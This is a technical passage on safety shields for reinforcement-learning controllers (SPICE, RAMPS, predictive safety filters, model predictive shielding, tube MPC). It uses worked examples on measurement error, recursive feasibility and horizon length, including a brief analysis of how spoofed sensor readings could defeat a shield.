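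If each component of the measured state can be off by up to η, the inequality for step j needs an extra tightening of η‖pᵀAʲ‖₁. A measurement error enters a plan only once, unlike model error, which enters anew at every step. The extra tightening for the car's speed limit is 0.02 at any horizon. But in a system that multiplies its state by 1.5 at every step, the effect of a measurement error grows 58-fold in ten steps.

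Li and Bastani suggest treating errors in the estimated state as part of the model's random disturbance, which is simpler but can be more restrictive. When a shield learns ε from measured speeds, each recorded transition contains a reading from before the action and one from after it. In the worst case, the errors in these readings add 0.04 to the car's own 0.01, so ε is 0.05 and the limits are a₀ ≤ 0.5 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.

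Recorded data may also not show a measurement error at all. If the speedometer always reads 0.02 too low, both readings are wrong by the same amount, and their difference is correct. The ε estimated from the held-out errors is then 0.01, the same as for a perfect speedometer. At a reading of 0.9, the shield allows an acceleration of 0.9, and the true speed can reach 1.02. More data from the same speedometer would not reveal the error, so someone has to check it against another instrument.

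An attacker who can alter the readings by at most 0.02 cannot break the guarantee if the shield allows for errors of that size, because the constraints already assume the worst error. This holds only if the bound is a true worst case. If the designer sets it at the 99th percentile of errors in normal operation, an attacker can produce errors above the bound whenever those errors would do the most damage.

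Beyond the bound, the attacker can make the shield approve unsafe actions. Suppose the car is travelling at 0.95 and the attacker makes the speedometer read 0.5. The shield then allows accelerations of more than 4, so it approves the policy's proposed acceleration of 1 and the car reaches about 1.05. If the reading stays at 0.5, the car speeds up at every step while the shield's constraints appear to be satisfied by a wide margin. A false reading of 1.5 would instead make the shield require a deceleration of at least 5.3. If the brakes can't provide it, the backup controller takes over and may stop the car on an open road.

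A designer could compare each reading with the speed the model predicts from the previous reading. Untampered readings can differ from this prediction by up to 0.05, so the check would catch a sudden drop from 0.95 to 0.5. But an attacker who sets each reading 0.05 below the prediction would always pass the check, and after ten steps the car could be travelling about 0.5 faster than its speedometer shows.

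## Can the shield run out of safe actions, and what prevents it?

The guarantees of SPICE and RAMPS hold only while some action satisfies the shield's constraints. Neither design ensures that one always exists, so a shield can allow an action and have no acceptable action left one or two steps later.

### Driving towards a wall

Suppose a car is at distance d from a wall and approaches it at speed v. In each step,

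d := d − 0.1v and v := v + 0.1a,

where the acceleration a lies between −1 and 1. The model is exact, the safety requirement is d ≥ 0, and the shield looks five steps ahead.

At d = 0.45 and v = 1, a crash is unavoidable. Full braking lowers the speed by 0.1 per step, so the car covers 0.1 in the first step, 0.09 in the second and so on, and needs 0.55 to stop.

| Step | Distance under full braking | Speed |
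|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.4 |
| 7 | −0.04 | 0.3 |

The shield checks only steps 1 to 5, which are all safe. Its strictest constraint is the one for step 5:

0.45 − 0.5 − 0.01(4a₀ + 3a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃) ≥ 0.

If the car brakes fully from the second step on, this constraint allows any a₀ up to 0.25. So the shield would let the policy accelerate a car that can no longer stop before the wall. With a₀ = 0.25, the car reaches the wall one step earlier, at a speed of 0.625 instead of 0.4.

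If the policy brakes fully instead, the shield still runs out of plans. One step later, at d = 0.35, the only acceptable plan is to keep braking fully, which brings the car exactly to the wall at the end of the horizon. Another step later, at d = 0.26, the horizon includes step 7, and no plan satisfies the constraints.

The mistake happened earlier, at d = 0.55 and v = 1. The car had barely enough room to stop, but the five-step shield would have let it coast, and one step of coasting leads to d = 0.45. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) warn of such states in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, where every constraint is satisfied but a future violation is unavoidable.

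Ambadkar and colleagues call these "trap" states and designed RAMPS's multi-step constraints to eliminate them. In their example, a pendulum has a limit on its angle, and its motor takes two steps to affect that angle. A one-step shield therefore can't protect the limit, but a shield with a horizon of two or more steps can. This solves only the part of the problem caused by the delay. The car's acceleration also takes two steps to affect the distance, but a horizon of five still leaves a trap because the car needs ten steps to stop.

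### Recursive feasibility

A shield has recursive feasibility if, whenever its constraints have a solution, they still have one after the system takes the chosen action. The five-step shield doesn't have this property. The SPICE theorem assumes a weaker property, realizable safety, which requires only that some sequence of actions keeps the constraints solvable.

Suppose the shield finds five actions that keep the car safe for five steps. After the car takes the first action, the other four still keep it safe for four steps. But the shield now needs a new five-step plan, and the old plan doesn't cover the fifth step.

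The tightening already covers model error, so model error doesn't add a further gap. In the speed-limit example, the tightening for the second step was 0.02, with 0.01 for each step's error. After the first step, the new problem tightens the same constraint by only 0.01. The first step's actual error has used up at most the other 0.01, so the rest of the old plan remains acceptable.

This argument assumes that the model and the constraints stay the same from one step to the next, but neither shield keeps both fixed. SPICE makes a new linear approximation at every step, so it checked the old plan against a different model. RAMPS keeps its model until the next refit, but measures its decay condition from the current margin. With λ = 0.5, it accepted the plan that took the margin from 0.1 to 0.09 and then to 0.03. After the first step, it requires the next margin to be at least 0.045, so the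 planned 0.03 is too small. Another plan may meet the condition, but the old plan doesn't guarantee that one exists.

### What SPICE and RAMPS do without a solution

When no action sequence satisfies the constraints, SPICE uses what Anderson and colleagues call a "simplistic" backup controller. RAMPS first tries shorter horizons and applies a backup policy if none of them works. The papers' safety theorems cover neither backup.

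Shortening the horizon doesn't help the car avoid the crash. With λ = 0.5 and full braking from d = 0.45, RAMPS would find plans of five, four, three and two steps in turn. At d = 0.11 and v = 0.6 it would find none, because an acceleration takes at least two steps to affect the distance. The backup policy would take control two steps before the car reaches the wall, too late to prevent the crash.

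Ambadkar and colleagues report that the constraints had a solution in over 98 per cent of steps, which they regard as evidence that the theorem's assumption holds well in practice. I find this less reassuring than it sounds, because it is a percentage of steps rather than runs. If the car took 200 steps to reach the wall and RAMPS had no solution in the last three, it would have had a solution in 98.5 per cent of steps, and the car would still have crashed.

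The figure also depends on the task. SafeHopper limits only the robot's velocity, which actions can change quickly, so long traps like the one in front of the wall are probably rarer in that task. A robot that must avoid obstacles at speed may enter such traps much more often.

### Ending every plan in a safe place

One remedy is a terminal constraint, which requires each predicted trajectory to end in a control-invariant set within the safe region. From any state in such a set, some choice of actions can keep the system in the set, and therefore safe, forever.

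For the car, the largest such set contains every state from which it can stop in time. If the speed is a multiple of 0.1, the condition is

d ≥ 0.5v² + 0.05v,

which gives 0.55 at v = 1. At speeds in between, the car needs up to 0.00125 more. The exact condition is a series of linear inequalities,

d ≥ 0.1mv − 0.005m(m − 1) for m = 0, 1, 2, …

The mth inequality requires that the car has not passed the wall after m steps of full braking. For speeds up to 1, the inequalities up to m = 10 imply all the others, so a shield can add them to its constraints and still solve a QP. At v = 1, the sixth inequality requires a distance of at least 0.45 and the seventh requires at least 0.49. The car at d = 0.45 satisfies the first six but not the seventh, so it crashes in the seventh step.

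Suppose the car is at d = 0.6 and v = 1, where it can still stop. The plain five-step shield allows even full acceleration, which leads to d = 0.5 and v = 1.1. Stopping from there takes a distance of 0.66, so the car can no longer stop in time. With the terminal constraint, the shield allows an acceleration of at most −0.5, which leads to d = 0.5 and v = 0.95. Stopping from there takes exactly 0.5.

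*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) explains the proof of recursive feasibility. We drop the first action of the old plan, keep the rest, and append an action that keeps the final state in the terminal set. Such an action exists because the set is control invariant. The new plan is complete, so the constraints have a solution at the next step too, and by induction at every later step. For the car, the appended action is one more step of full braking.

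This argument assumes an exact model. If the model is inexact, the appended action must keep the system in the terminal set whatever the error is, and the terminal constraint needs tightening like the others.

### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) based a shield called the predictive safety filter on this idea in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. Like SPICE and RAMPS, it looks for the plan whose first action is closest to the one the policy proposes. The terminal set must meet a condition slightly weaker than invariance. From any state in the set, a known controller must be able to keep the system within its limits, but the system may leave the set.

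With this weaker requirement, the full-length problem can stop having a solution. The filter then shortens the horizon by one step, and the rest of the last successful plan solves the shorter problem. If the full-length problem keeps failing, the filter shortens the horizon again at each step until the system reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over. RAMPS also shortens its horizon, but it doesn't require its plans to end in a particular set, so a plan can end right in front of the wall.

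In a simulation, a pendulum had to swing from hanging down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without going beyond 185 degrees. The terminal set contained angles within 30 degrees of hanging down and speeds of up to 30 degrees per second, and its controller applied no torque. Each plan had to return to this set within 20 steps. After eight episodes, about 30 seconds of experience, the pendulum reached the upright position without breaking a limit. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits.

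A simple terminal set is easier to find but can make a shield very restrictive. Suppose the car's designer doesn't know the stopping distances and uses only states with v ≤ 0 as the terminal set, meaning the car is stopped or moving away. The brakes can reduce speed by at most 0.5 in five steps, so the shield would find no plan at any speed above 0.5, even if the wall were 100 away. The designer would need a longer horizon, which makes each calculation larger, or a better terminal set, which takes more analysis beforehand.

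Adding a terminal constraint to SPICE would also be difficult because a set that is invariant under one linear approximation may not be invariant under the next. RAMPS is a better candidate because it has a single linear model, but every refit could still invalidate the set. For the simulated humanoid, the designer would also need a controller that provably keeps the robot within its limits from every state in the set.

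Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that their filter keeps the system safe with a chosen probability if the first planning problem has a solution and the model error is small enough. They also assume that some controller could steer the system back towards a planned path after a small deviation. The filter doesn't need a description of that controller, because it makes a new plan at every step.

### Recovering after an unexpected push

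A terminal constraint can't help if a disturbance larger than the assumed bound pushes the system into a state with no acceptable plan. In their 2021 paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger address this with soft constraints, which a plan may violate for a penalty. Their filter first calculates the smallest unavoidable violations, then selects the action closest to the policy's proposal that requires no larger ones.

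Softening the constraints always produces an action, but it doesn't ensure that the system returns to safety. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the constraints progressively along the plan and penalise a final state outside the terminal set. They prove that the total penalty falls at each step and the system returns to the states where the original filter works, provided the model is accurate again and the system is not too far from those states.

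A softened shield suits limits that a system can exceed temporarily. If a gust pushes the car to 1.2 when its speed limit is 1, the shield brakes until the car is below the limit again. For the car at d = 0.26 and v = 0.8, the shield minimises the violation by braking fully. This lowers the impact speed to 0.4, but the car still hits the wall.

### Keeping a backup policy within reach

Model predictive shielding simulates a fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) calls a state recoverable if the backup policy brings the system from it into an invariant set within N steps without a violation. The shield predicts the state that the learned policy's action would lead to and simulates the backup policy from there. The learned policy acts if that state is recoverable, and otherwise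 the backup policy acts.

The shield never runs out of safe actions if the system starts in a recoverable state and the shield's simulation is accurate. At each step, either the shield has just confirmed that the next state is recoverable, or the backup policy takes another step along a path that the shield has already confirmed. The system therefore always stays in a recoverable state.

Suppose the car's backup policy is full braking, the car is at d = 0.6 and v = 1, and the learned policy proposes to coast. Coasting would lead to d = 0.5, which isn't recoverable at that speed, so the car brakes fully. A shield with the terminal constraint would have chosen the milder −0.5, but model predictive shielding can choose only between the proposed action and the backup action. If the policy keeps proposing to coast, the car brakes for five steps, reaching d = 0.20 and v = 0.5. The shield then lets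 it coast for one step, so the learned policy can act again before the car has stopped.

A poor backup policy makes the shield intervene earlier. If the backup brakes only half as hard, the car needs a distance of 1.05 to stop from v = 1. The shield then overrides coasting at any distance below 1.15, compared with 0.65 when the backup brakes fully.

Bastani's backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy steers the system toward a resting point, such as a walking robot standing upright, and a second controller holds it there. Only the second controller needs a proof, because the shield simulates the recovery policy before relying on it. The recovery policy can therefore be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. If it performs badly, the shield intervenes more often, but the system stays safe.

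Bastani tested this on a simulated cart-pole, using a policy trained on 200-step runs to control 1,000-step runs. All visited states were safe with the shield, compared with almost none without it. A version without the recovery policy was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the region around its resting points.

In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that model predictive shielding is a special case of another method, gatekeeper. A gatekeeper plan follows the learned policy for some time before switching to the backup, and model predictive shielding is the case where the switch comes after one step. They compare such methods by the set of states in which each leaves the learned policy's action unchanged.

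The original method needs a known model without randomness. Li and Bastani's shield extends it to random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses Gaussian processes to learn the model from data and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. But it assumes that the designer already has a linear backup controller and a set of states that the system never leaves under this controller. SPICE and RAMPS were meant to work without such prior knowledge, and it would be the hardest part of this approach to supply for them.

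### A backup that also makes progress

A backup policy designed only for safety can stop a system from doing its job. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot with an obstacle between it and its goal. Each time the learned policy proposes driving straight ahead, the backup policy stops the robot, so the robot never goes around the obstacle.

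When the learned policy proposes an unsafe action, their dynamic version searches five steps ahead for the action sequence with the highest expected reward. Every state along the way must be recoverable under the original backup policy. If the search finds no such sequence, the backup policy acts as before. The guarantee is therefore the same, but the robot can steer around the obstacle.

On eight tasks with moving obstacles, Banerjee and colleagues report an average of 24.7 interventions per episode, compared with 124.1 for ordinary model predictive shielding. However, their results for the individual tasks average 21.3 and 90.4, which agrees with the 76 per cent reduction they give elsewhere in the paper. The reduction varied widely between tasks. In the hardest task with two rotating walls, interventions fell from 239.8 to 24.2 for a robot that could accelerate in any direction. For a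 two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles, they fell only from 144.9 to 105.2.

Each search took 0.4 seconds on average, about a thousand times as long as a typical RAMPS calculation. Banerjee and colleagues used unoptimised Python on a single processor core, so a faster version is possible. But an exhaustive search would grow exponentially with the number of steps. The method also needs a perfect model without randomness.

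### Inductive invariants

All the methods so far search for a safe action while the system is running. A designer can instead prove in advance that one always exists, using an inductive invariant. This is a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves under a given controller. The designer only has to prove that a single step from any state in the set stays in the set, because every later step also starts there.

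For the car, the controller is full braking and the set is given by the stopping distance. Suppose v is a multiple of 0.1 and d is at least 0.5v² + 0.05v. After one braking step, the distance is at least

0.5v² + 0.05v − 0.1v = 0.5v² − 0.05v,

which is exactly the stopping distance for the new speed, v − 0.1. The condition therefore still holds.

Substituting one step of full braking into the inequality for m gives its weakest precondition, which is the inequality for m + 1. A five-step shield has a solution whenever the current state satisfies the inequalities up to m = 5, and the invariant includes all of these. For speeds up to 1, substitutions after m = 10 add no new constraints, so the inequalities up to m = 10 cover an infinite horizon.

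At run time, the shield only has to check whether the policy's action would keep the next state in the invariant set. The method in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) builds such sets automatically. It fits a simple program to a trained neural network and searches for an invariant that proves the program safe. If the invariant covers only some of the starting states, the method adds another program for the rest. The network acts as long as the predicted next state lies in an invariant, and otherwise the program acts.

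REVEL applies the same principle during training and repeatedly updates its simple controller to follow the improving network. Banerjee and colleagues left REVEL out of their tasks with moving obstacles because it requires a description of the environment that is hard to write for those tasks. On one of the tasks with fixed obstacles, REVEL intervened 33.8 times per episode on average, while ordinary model predictive shielding never intervened.

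SPICE and RAMPS avoid this preparation by learning a model and checking a few steps at a time, but as a result they don't guarantee recursive feasibility. An invariant requires a description of the system that is correct everywhere in the set, which a model that is still being learned can't provide.

### Safety games

If a system has finitely many states, a computer can find the largest safe set by solving a safety game. One player chooses the actions and wins by staying safe forever, while the other chooses the worst outcome the model allows.

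We can turn the car into such a game by allowing only speeds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, distances from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and accelerations of −1, 0 and 1. This gives 1,111 states. In the first round, the computer marks every state from which the car will hit the wall in the next step. In each later round, it marks every state in which all actions lead to a marked state. It marks the state with d = 0.45 and v = 1 in the seventh round. After ten rounds, it has no more states to mark, and 220 states are lost.

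The shield then allows every action that leads to an unmarked state. It can't run out of such actions, because the computer would have marked any state without one. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues work this way, and research on the approach continues, including August 2026 work by Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner.

Distance and speed are continuous, so the designer has to group their values into cells, which is called a finite abstraction. If a system in one cell could move to any of several others, the game is solved for the worst of them. Suppose the car's distance cells are 0.05 wide. A step of 0.09 may move the car down by one cell or two, so it counts as two. Even a step of 0.01 may take it into the next cell, so it counts as one. Over a full stop from v = 1, these worst cases add up to 15 cells, or 0.75, although the car needs only 0.55.

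Smaller cells reduce this loss but increase the number of states. With 100 cells per state dimension, a two-dimensional system has 10,000 states, a four-dimensional system has 100 million, and an eight-dimensional system has 10 quadrillion. Schoellig and colleagues describe the same exponential growth for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a related method that computes safe sets for continuous systems on a grid. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) put the limit for explicit calculations of this kind at three or four state dimensions, while the simulated humanoid has 348.

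### Checking the rules before the system runs

A designer can also keep the continuous state and check whether the shield's rules ever contradict each other. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this with automated reasoning before the system runs. Rules are realizable if every state has an action that satisfies them. This requirement is much stronger than SPICE's realizable safety, which concerns a single starting state.

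The rule "the next distance must be at least 0" is not realizable for the car, because at d = 0.05 and v = 1 it will be past the wall in the next step whatever it does. The rule "keep at least the stopping distance" always leaves an action for a car that starts with enough distance, because full braking satisfies it. The check would reveal the flaw in the first rule before deployment, but the designer would still have to find the second rule. The method also covers rules that depend on the past, such as a ban on driving in loops.

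Checks made in advance normally rely on fixed assumptions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes them adjustable by leaving unknown quantities as symbols in the proof. Suppose the car's strongest braking is b instead of 1. Its stopping distance is then

v²/(2b) + 0.05v,

apart from the small rounding effect between speeds. A proof for every positive b needs to be done only once. If the designer knows at first only that b is at least 0.5, the shield keeps a distance of 1.05 at v = 1. When measurements show that b is at least 1, the shield inserts the new value and the distance shrinks to 0.55.

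The shield therefore becomes less restrictive as it gathers data, without a new proof. Its guarantee is probabilistic, because the measurements could be misleading. An expert still has to write the model and help prove it safe, and the proof covers only the unknowns that the expert included. If the proof treats b as a symbol but assumes a flat road, more braking data will not make the shield safe on a hill.

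### When stopping is harmless

Recursive feasibility is easy to achieve if the system can stop at any time without causing harm. Suppose the car's action set its speed directly, so that d := d − 0.1u, where u is the chosen speed. The action u = 0 would leave the car where it is, so every safe state would have a safe action. The shield would only have to look one step ahead, without a terminal set, backup simulation or invariant.

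Such an action has to take effect at once, and the state it leads to has to remain safe. Stopping the original car doesn't meet the first condition, because it takes up to ten steps. Switching off a drone's motors doesn't meet the second, because the drone falls. The drone can hover instead, but hovering needs a working controller, and a drone in fast flight must first slow down. A car on a motorway can stop before it reaches an obstacle, but the car behind may then hit it, so a designer who uses stopping as the backup has to include the traffic behind in both the model and the safety requirement.

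## How many steps ahead should the shield look?

A longer horizon would have kept the car from hitting the wall. But model errors add up with each step, and eventually there is no plan the shield can accept, so SPICE looks five steps ahead and RAMPS at most five.

### How soon an action takes effect

The horizon has to be long enough for an action to affect the constrained quantity. The number of steps this takes is the constraint's relative degree. For a face of the safe region with weights p, it is the smallest r for which pᵀAʳ⁻¹B is not zero, because this expression is the effect of an action on the weighted sum of the state variables r steps later.

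In the pendulum example of Ambadkar and colleagues, the state consists of the angle θ and the angular velocity ω, and the action u is a torque. With a mass and length of 1 and time steps of 0.05 seconds, their model becomes

θ := θ + 0.05ω and ω := ω + 0.15u + g(θ),

where g(θ) is the effect of gravity. Suppose the angle has to stay below a limit. The next angle, θ + 0.05ω, doesn't contain the torque, so a one-step shield can't influence it. The angle after two steps contains 0.05 × 0.15u = 0.0075u, so the relative degree is two. Gravity changes the predicted angles but not the relative degree. A limit on the angular velocity would have a relative degree of one.

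The relative degree also depends on how the model divides time into steps. If a simulator uses the new velocity to update the angle, the torque already changes the angle by 0.0075u after one step.

The relative degree is only a lower limit on the horizon, as the example of the car in front of the wall showed. The horizon the shield needs is closer to the stopping time. Suppose the torque can lie between −2 and 2, and the pendulum is moving towards its limit at 3 radians per second. At that speed it covers 0.3 radians in two steps, and full torque in the opposite direction reduces this by only 0.015 radians. Without gravity, the pendulum would need ten steps to stop.

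The relative degree is harder to determine with a learned model, because regression rarely estimates a coefficient as exactly zero. If it estimates that a torque u changes the next angle by 0.0001u, the definition gives a relative degree of one, and RAMPS would include a constraint on the next angle. Whenever the pendulum approaches its limit too fast for the decay condition, only an impossibly large torque could satisfy that constraint. The designer has to treat such small values as zero or work out the relative degree from the physics.

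### A system in which four steps are too many

Consider a system whose state is a single number x, with

x := 2x + u + w.

The action u lies between −2 and 2, the error w between −0.1 and 0.1, and x must stay between −1 and 1. Without any action, x doubles at every step.

This system is easy to keep safe. The action u = −2x cancels the doubling and leaves only the latest error, so x stays within 0.1 of zero from the next step on. The action is available in every safe state because 2x is never larger than 2 in size.

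However, the shield's tightening grows with every step. An error of 0.1 in the first step becomes 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third, and each step adds a new error of 0.1. After j steps, the accumulated error is 0.1(2ʲ − 1).

| Step | Accumulated error | Allowed range for the predicted state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | none |

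At step 4, the predicted state would have to be at most −0.5 to respect the upper limit and at least 0.5 to respect the lower one. A shield with a horizon of four therefore finds no acceptable plan in any state, even at x = 0.

With a horizon of one step, the shield requires 2x + u to lie between −0.9 and 0.9. Horizons of two and three steps allow exactly the same first actions, because later actions can always bring the predicted state back to zero. Looking further ahead therefore has no benefit in this system, and with a horizon of four steps the shield stops working.

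A more accurate model extends the usable horizon surprisingly little. Reducing the error bound from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the longest usable horizon from three steps to six. Each halving of the error adds about one step.

Shorter time steps don't help either. If we split each step in two, the state grows by a factor of about 1.41 per half-step, and an error bound of about 0.041 per half-step adds up to the same 0.1 over a full step. The shield can then look six half-steps ahead, which is the same length of time as before.

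The decay condition in RAMPS also uses up part of the range. In this example, the constraints for step j can have a solution only if λʲ plus the accumulated error is at most 1. Three steps remain possible with λ = 0.5, but two are too many with λ = 0.9, because 0.81 + 0.3 is greater than 1.

Systems that don't amplify errors allow much longer horizons. If the car from the earlier examples has to keep its speed between 0 and 1, with an error of at most 0.01 per step, its shield doesn't run out of plans until the horizon reaches 51 steps. In a system where old errors fade, the horizon could be as long as the designer liked.

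### One plan for all errors

The failure at four steps occurs because a single sequence of actions must work for every possible error. Suppose x is 0 and the plan is to do nothing. If every error is +0.1, the next four states are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5. If every error is −0.1, they are −0.1, −0.3, −0.7 and −1.5. The two paths end 3 apart, but the safe region is only 2 wide. Changing the plan moves both paths by the same amount, so no plan can keep both inside.

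A real controller can wait to see the first error before choosing its next action. It can respond with −0.2 if the error takes x to 0.1, or with +0.2 if the error takes x to −0.1. Either response would be harmful in the other case. For example, if the first error took x to −0.1, an action of −0.2 followed by another error of −0.1 would take x to −0.5.

Logicians write "there is" as ∃ and "for every" as ∀, and the difference lies in the order of these symbols. The shield checks whether

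∃u₀ ∃u₁ … ∃u_H₋₁ ∀w₀ ∀w₁ … ∀w_H₋₁: all H states are safe.

A controller that observes each new state needs only

∃u₀ ∀w₀ ∃u₁ ∀w₁ … ∃u_H₋₁ ∀w_H₋₁: all H states are safe.

In the second line, u₁ comes after w₀, so it can depend on the value of w₀. If the first line is true, so is the second, because the controller can ignore the errors and follow the fixed plan. The converse fails for the doubling system with a horizon of four.

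Giving the shield the error in advance doesn't always improve its response. When the car had only an upper speed limit, the worst error was always upward, so the best response was the same either way. Advance information helps only when different errors call for different responses, as they do when a quantity has both an upper and a lower limit.

### In what sense the condition is no longer the weakest

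When the action sequence is fixed, the model is linear and the safe region is a single polyhedron, the shield's inequalities are still a weakest precondition. If a sequence violates one of them, some combination of errors within the bound takes the system out of the safe region.

The shield accepts the first action only if some fixed sequence starting with it satisfies all the inequalities. This is stricter than the weakest condition under which a controller could keep the system safe after that action. Anderson and colleagues' definition of a safe action, which requires a sequence of follow-up actions, already includes this stricter requirement.

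To get the weakest condition on the first action, the shield would have to eliminate an action along with each future state. In the doubling system with a horizon of four, the last state is safe whatever the error if 2x₃ + u₃ is between −0.9 and 0.9. Some u₃ achieves this whenever x₃ is between −1.45 and 1.45, which includes every safe state. So x₃ only has to be safe, and the same argument applies to x₂ and x₁. The first action therefore only has to keep 2x₀ + u₀ between −0.9 and 0.9, however long the horizon.

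For larger systems, this elimination can take a lot of computation. To remove one variable from a set of linear inequalities, the standard method combines every upper limit on the variable with every lower limit. Ten of each produce 100 new inequalities. If those split evenly, the next elimination produces 2,500, and the one after that produces over 1.5 million, although many of them may be redundant. An action of the simulated humanoid contains 17 numbers, and the shield would have to eliminate all of them for every step after the first. SPICE and RAMPS avoid the problem by keeping all the actions as variables in one QP.

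### Planning with feedback rules

Control engineers have a cheaper remedy called tube model predictive control. Instead of planning fixed actions, the controller plans rules of the form

u = Kx + v.

The designer chooses the matrix K in advance to counteract deviations, and the optimiser chooses a new v for each step of the plan. The "tube" is a sequence of sets that contain the state whatever the errors are.

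In the doubling system, K = −2 is a good choice because it makes the next state 2x − 2x + v + w = v + w, so the tube extends 0.1 to either side of the predicted state at every step. However, the reactions use up part of the action's range. If x can deviate by 0.1, the term −2x can deviate by 0.2, so the planned actions after the first have to stay between −1.8 and 1.8. The first action can use the full range because the current state is already known. With these limits, the tube allows exactly the same first actions as the weakest condition, at any horizon.

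A poor choice of K loses much of this advantage. With K = −1.2, a deviation shrinks by only a fifth at each step, so the tube can grow to 0.5 on either side and the reactions can use up 0.6 of the action's range. Even with the best K, the shield may reject some safe actions in other systems, because a controller could react in ways that no rule of this form describes.

For the kind of error that SPICE and RAMPS assume, tubes would need only modest changes to the QP. The tightening would use powers of A + BK instead of powers of A, and the limits on later actions would also need tightening. The shield would still execute only the first action, so it would never apply the feedback rule. But each new model would need a suitable K, which RAMPS could compute once per refit and SPICE would have to compute at every step.

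More general tubes require more computation. Saccani, Ferrari-Trecate and colleagues (2023), in *Homothetic tube model predictive control with multi-step predictors*, also allow for uncertainty in the model's matrices. They fix the shape of the tube in advance and let the optimiser choose its position and size at each step. Their controller still solves a QP, but with many extra variables and constraints for every corner of the shape. A box has four corners in two dimensions but 2³⁴⁸ in the 348 dimensions of the humanoid. This design makes the controller recursively feasible, provided that its plans end in a terminal set that the rule u = Kx keeps invariant whatever value the uncertainty takes.

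Saccani and colleagues reduce the accumulated error in another way, by fitting a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead. This can give smaller error bounds than applying a one-step model repeatedly, especially when the one-step model leaves out something important, such as a hidden part of the state. But the separate predictors aren't perfectly consistent, so the controller makes a new plan only once every few steps and executes a block of actions in between. A shield built this way would have to approve several actions at once, before the policy had seen the states in which it would take them.

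A designer could also limit the probability of a violation instead of guarding against the worst case, as in the predictive safety filters that Schoellig and colleagues call chance-constrained. Suppose the errors in the doubling system are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. If the plan aims for zero, the probability that the state is unsafe is about 4 per cent after four steps and about 40 per cent after five. A shield that tolerates 5 per cent could therefore look four steps ahead. That is only one step more than the worst case allows, whereas feedback removes the limit.

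### What the horizon experiments found

Anderson and colleagues ran SPICE with several horizons on each of their ten tasks. A horizon of one gave poor safety on most of them, because the system easily reached states with no safe action left. In a task where a robot had to get around an obstacle, violations fell steadily as the horizon grew.

Very long horizons increased violations again on several other tasks, including adaptive cruise control, a car climbing out of a valley and a noisy two-dimensional road. Anderson and colleagues explain that the model's errors accumulate until the constraints have no solution, and SPICE then relies on its simple backup controller. They chose a horizon of five steps as a compromise for all ten tasks, but expect tuning it for each task would give better results. Shorter and longer horizons also reduced the reward a little on some tasks.

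Their explanation fits the doubling system, but the experiments don't separate the possible causes. SPICE's local approximation also becomes less accurate as the system moves away from the point where the approximation is centred, which would cause errors even if earlier ones faded. Anderson and colleagues suggest using a richer model class, which would address this problem. But in an unstable system, a more accurate model extends the horizon only slowly as long as the shield plans fixed actions.

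Ambadkar and colleagues found the same two limits when they varied the horizon in RAMPS. The horizon had to be long enough for actions to affect the constraints and short enough to keep the accumulated error small. They too set the maximum to five steps, which is a quarter of a second for a pendulum with 0.05-second steps.

### Searching for the longest horizon that works

At every time step, RAMPS looks for the longest horizon, up to five steps, for which the QP has a solution. The shortest horizon it considers is the largest relative degree of any active constraint. It uses a binary search, trying longer horizons if the QP has a solution and shorter ones if it doesn't. This works because a plan that satisfies the constraints over one horizon also satisfies them over any shorter one. With at most five candidates, the search solves at most three QPs.

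In the doubling system with λ = 0.5, RAMPS would find a solution for three steps but not for four, so it would use three. A shield with a fixed horizon of four or five would call its backup controller at every step. The search therefore handles accumulated error well, with little overhead.

However, it can't tell whether a long horizon fails because of accumulated error or because the system is in danger. Shortening the horizon is sensible in the first case, but in the second it removes the constraints that detected the danger, as happened with the car in front of the wall. A designer can partly separate the two cases in advance. If a quantity has an upper and a lower limit, the accumulated errors must leave some room between them. For a given model, this doesn't depend on the state, so the designer can check it before the system runs. In the doubling system, this check rules out horizons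 above three. If a horizon of three steps or fewer then fails during operation, accumulated error alone can't be the reason, and the shield could treat the failure as a warning.

Although 98 per cent of steps had a solution, the search means this figure doesn't show how often the shield could look all five steps ahead.

SPICE and RAMPS add constraints with each extra step, so a longer horizon can only make them stricter. A longer horizon has the opposite effect in a predictive safety filter, because a plan with more steps can reach the terminal set from more states. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as a way to get a large safe region from a small, simple terminal set. Constraint tightening still limits how far ahead such a filter can look if it plans fixed actions.

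### Looking up to 200 steps ahead

Shields for systems with finitely many states can look much further. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested horizons from 6 to 200 steps in five simulated environments with between 202 and 2,000 states. The shield is given the possible transitions between states and estimates their probabilities from data. It allows an action if the safest behaviour afterwards would have at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding unsafe states for the whole horizon, even under the worst probabilities consistent with its estimates. If no action meets this standard, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

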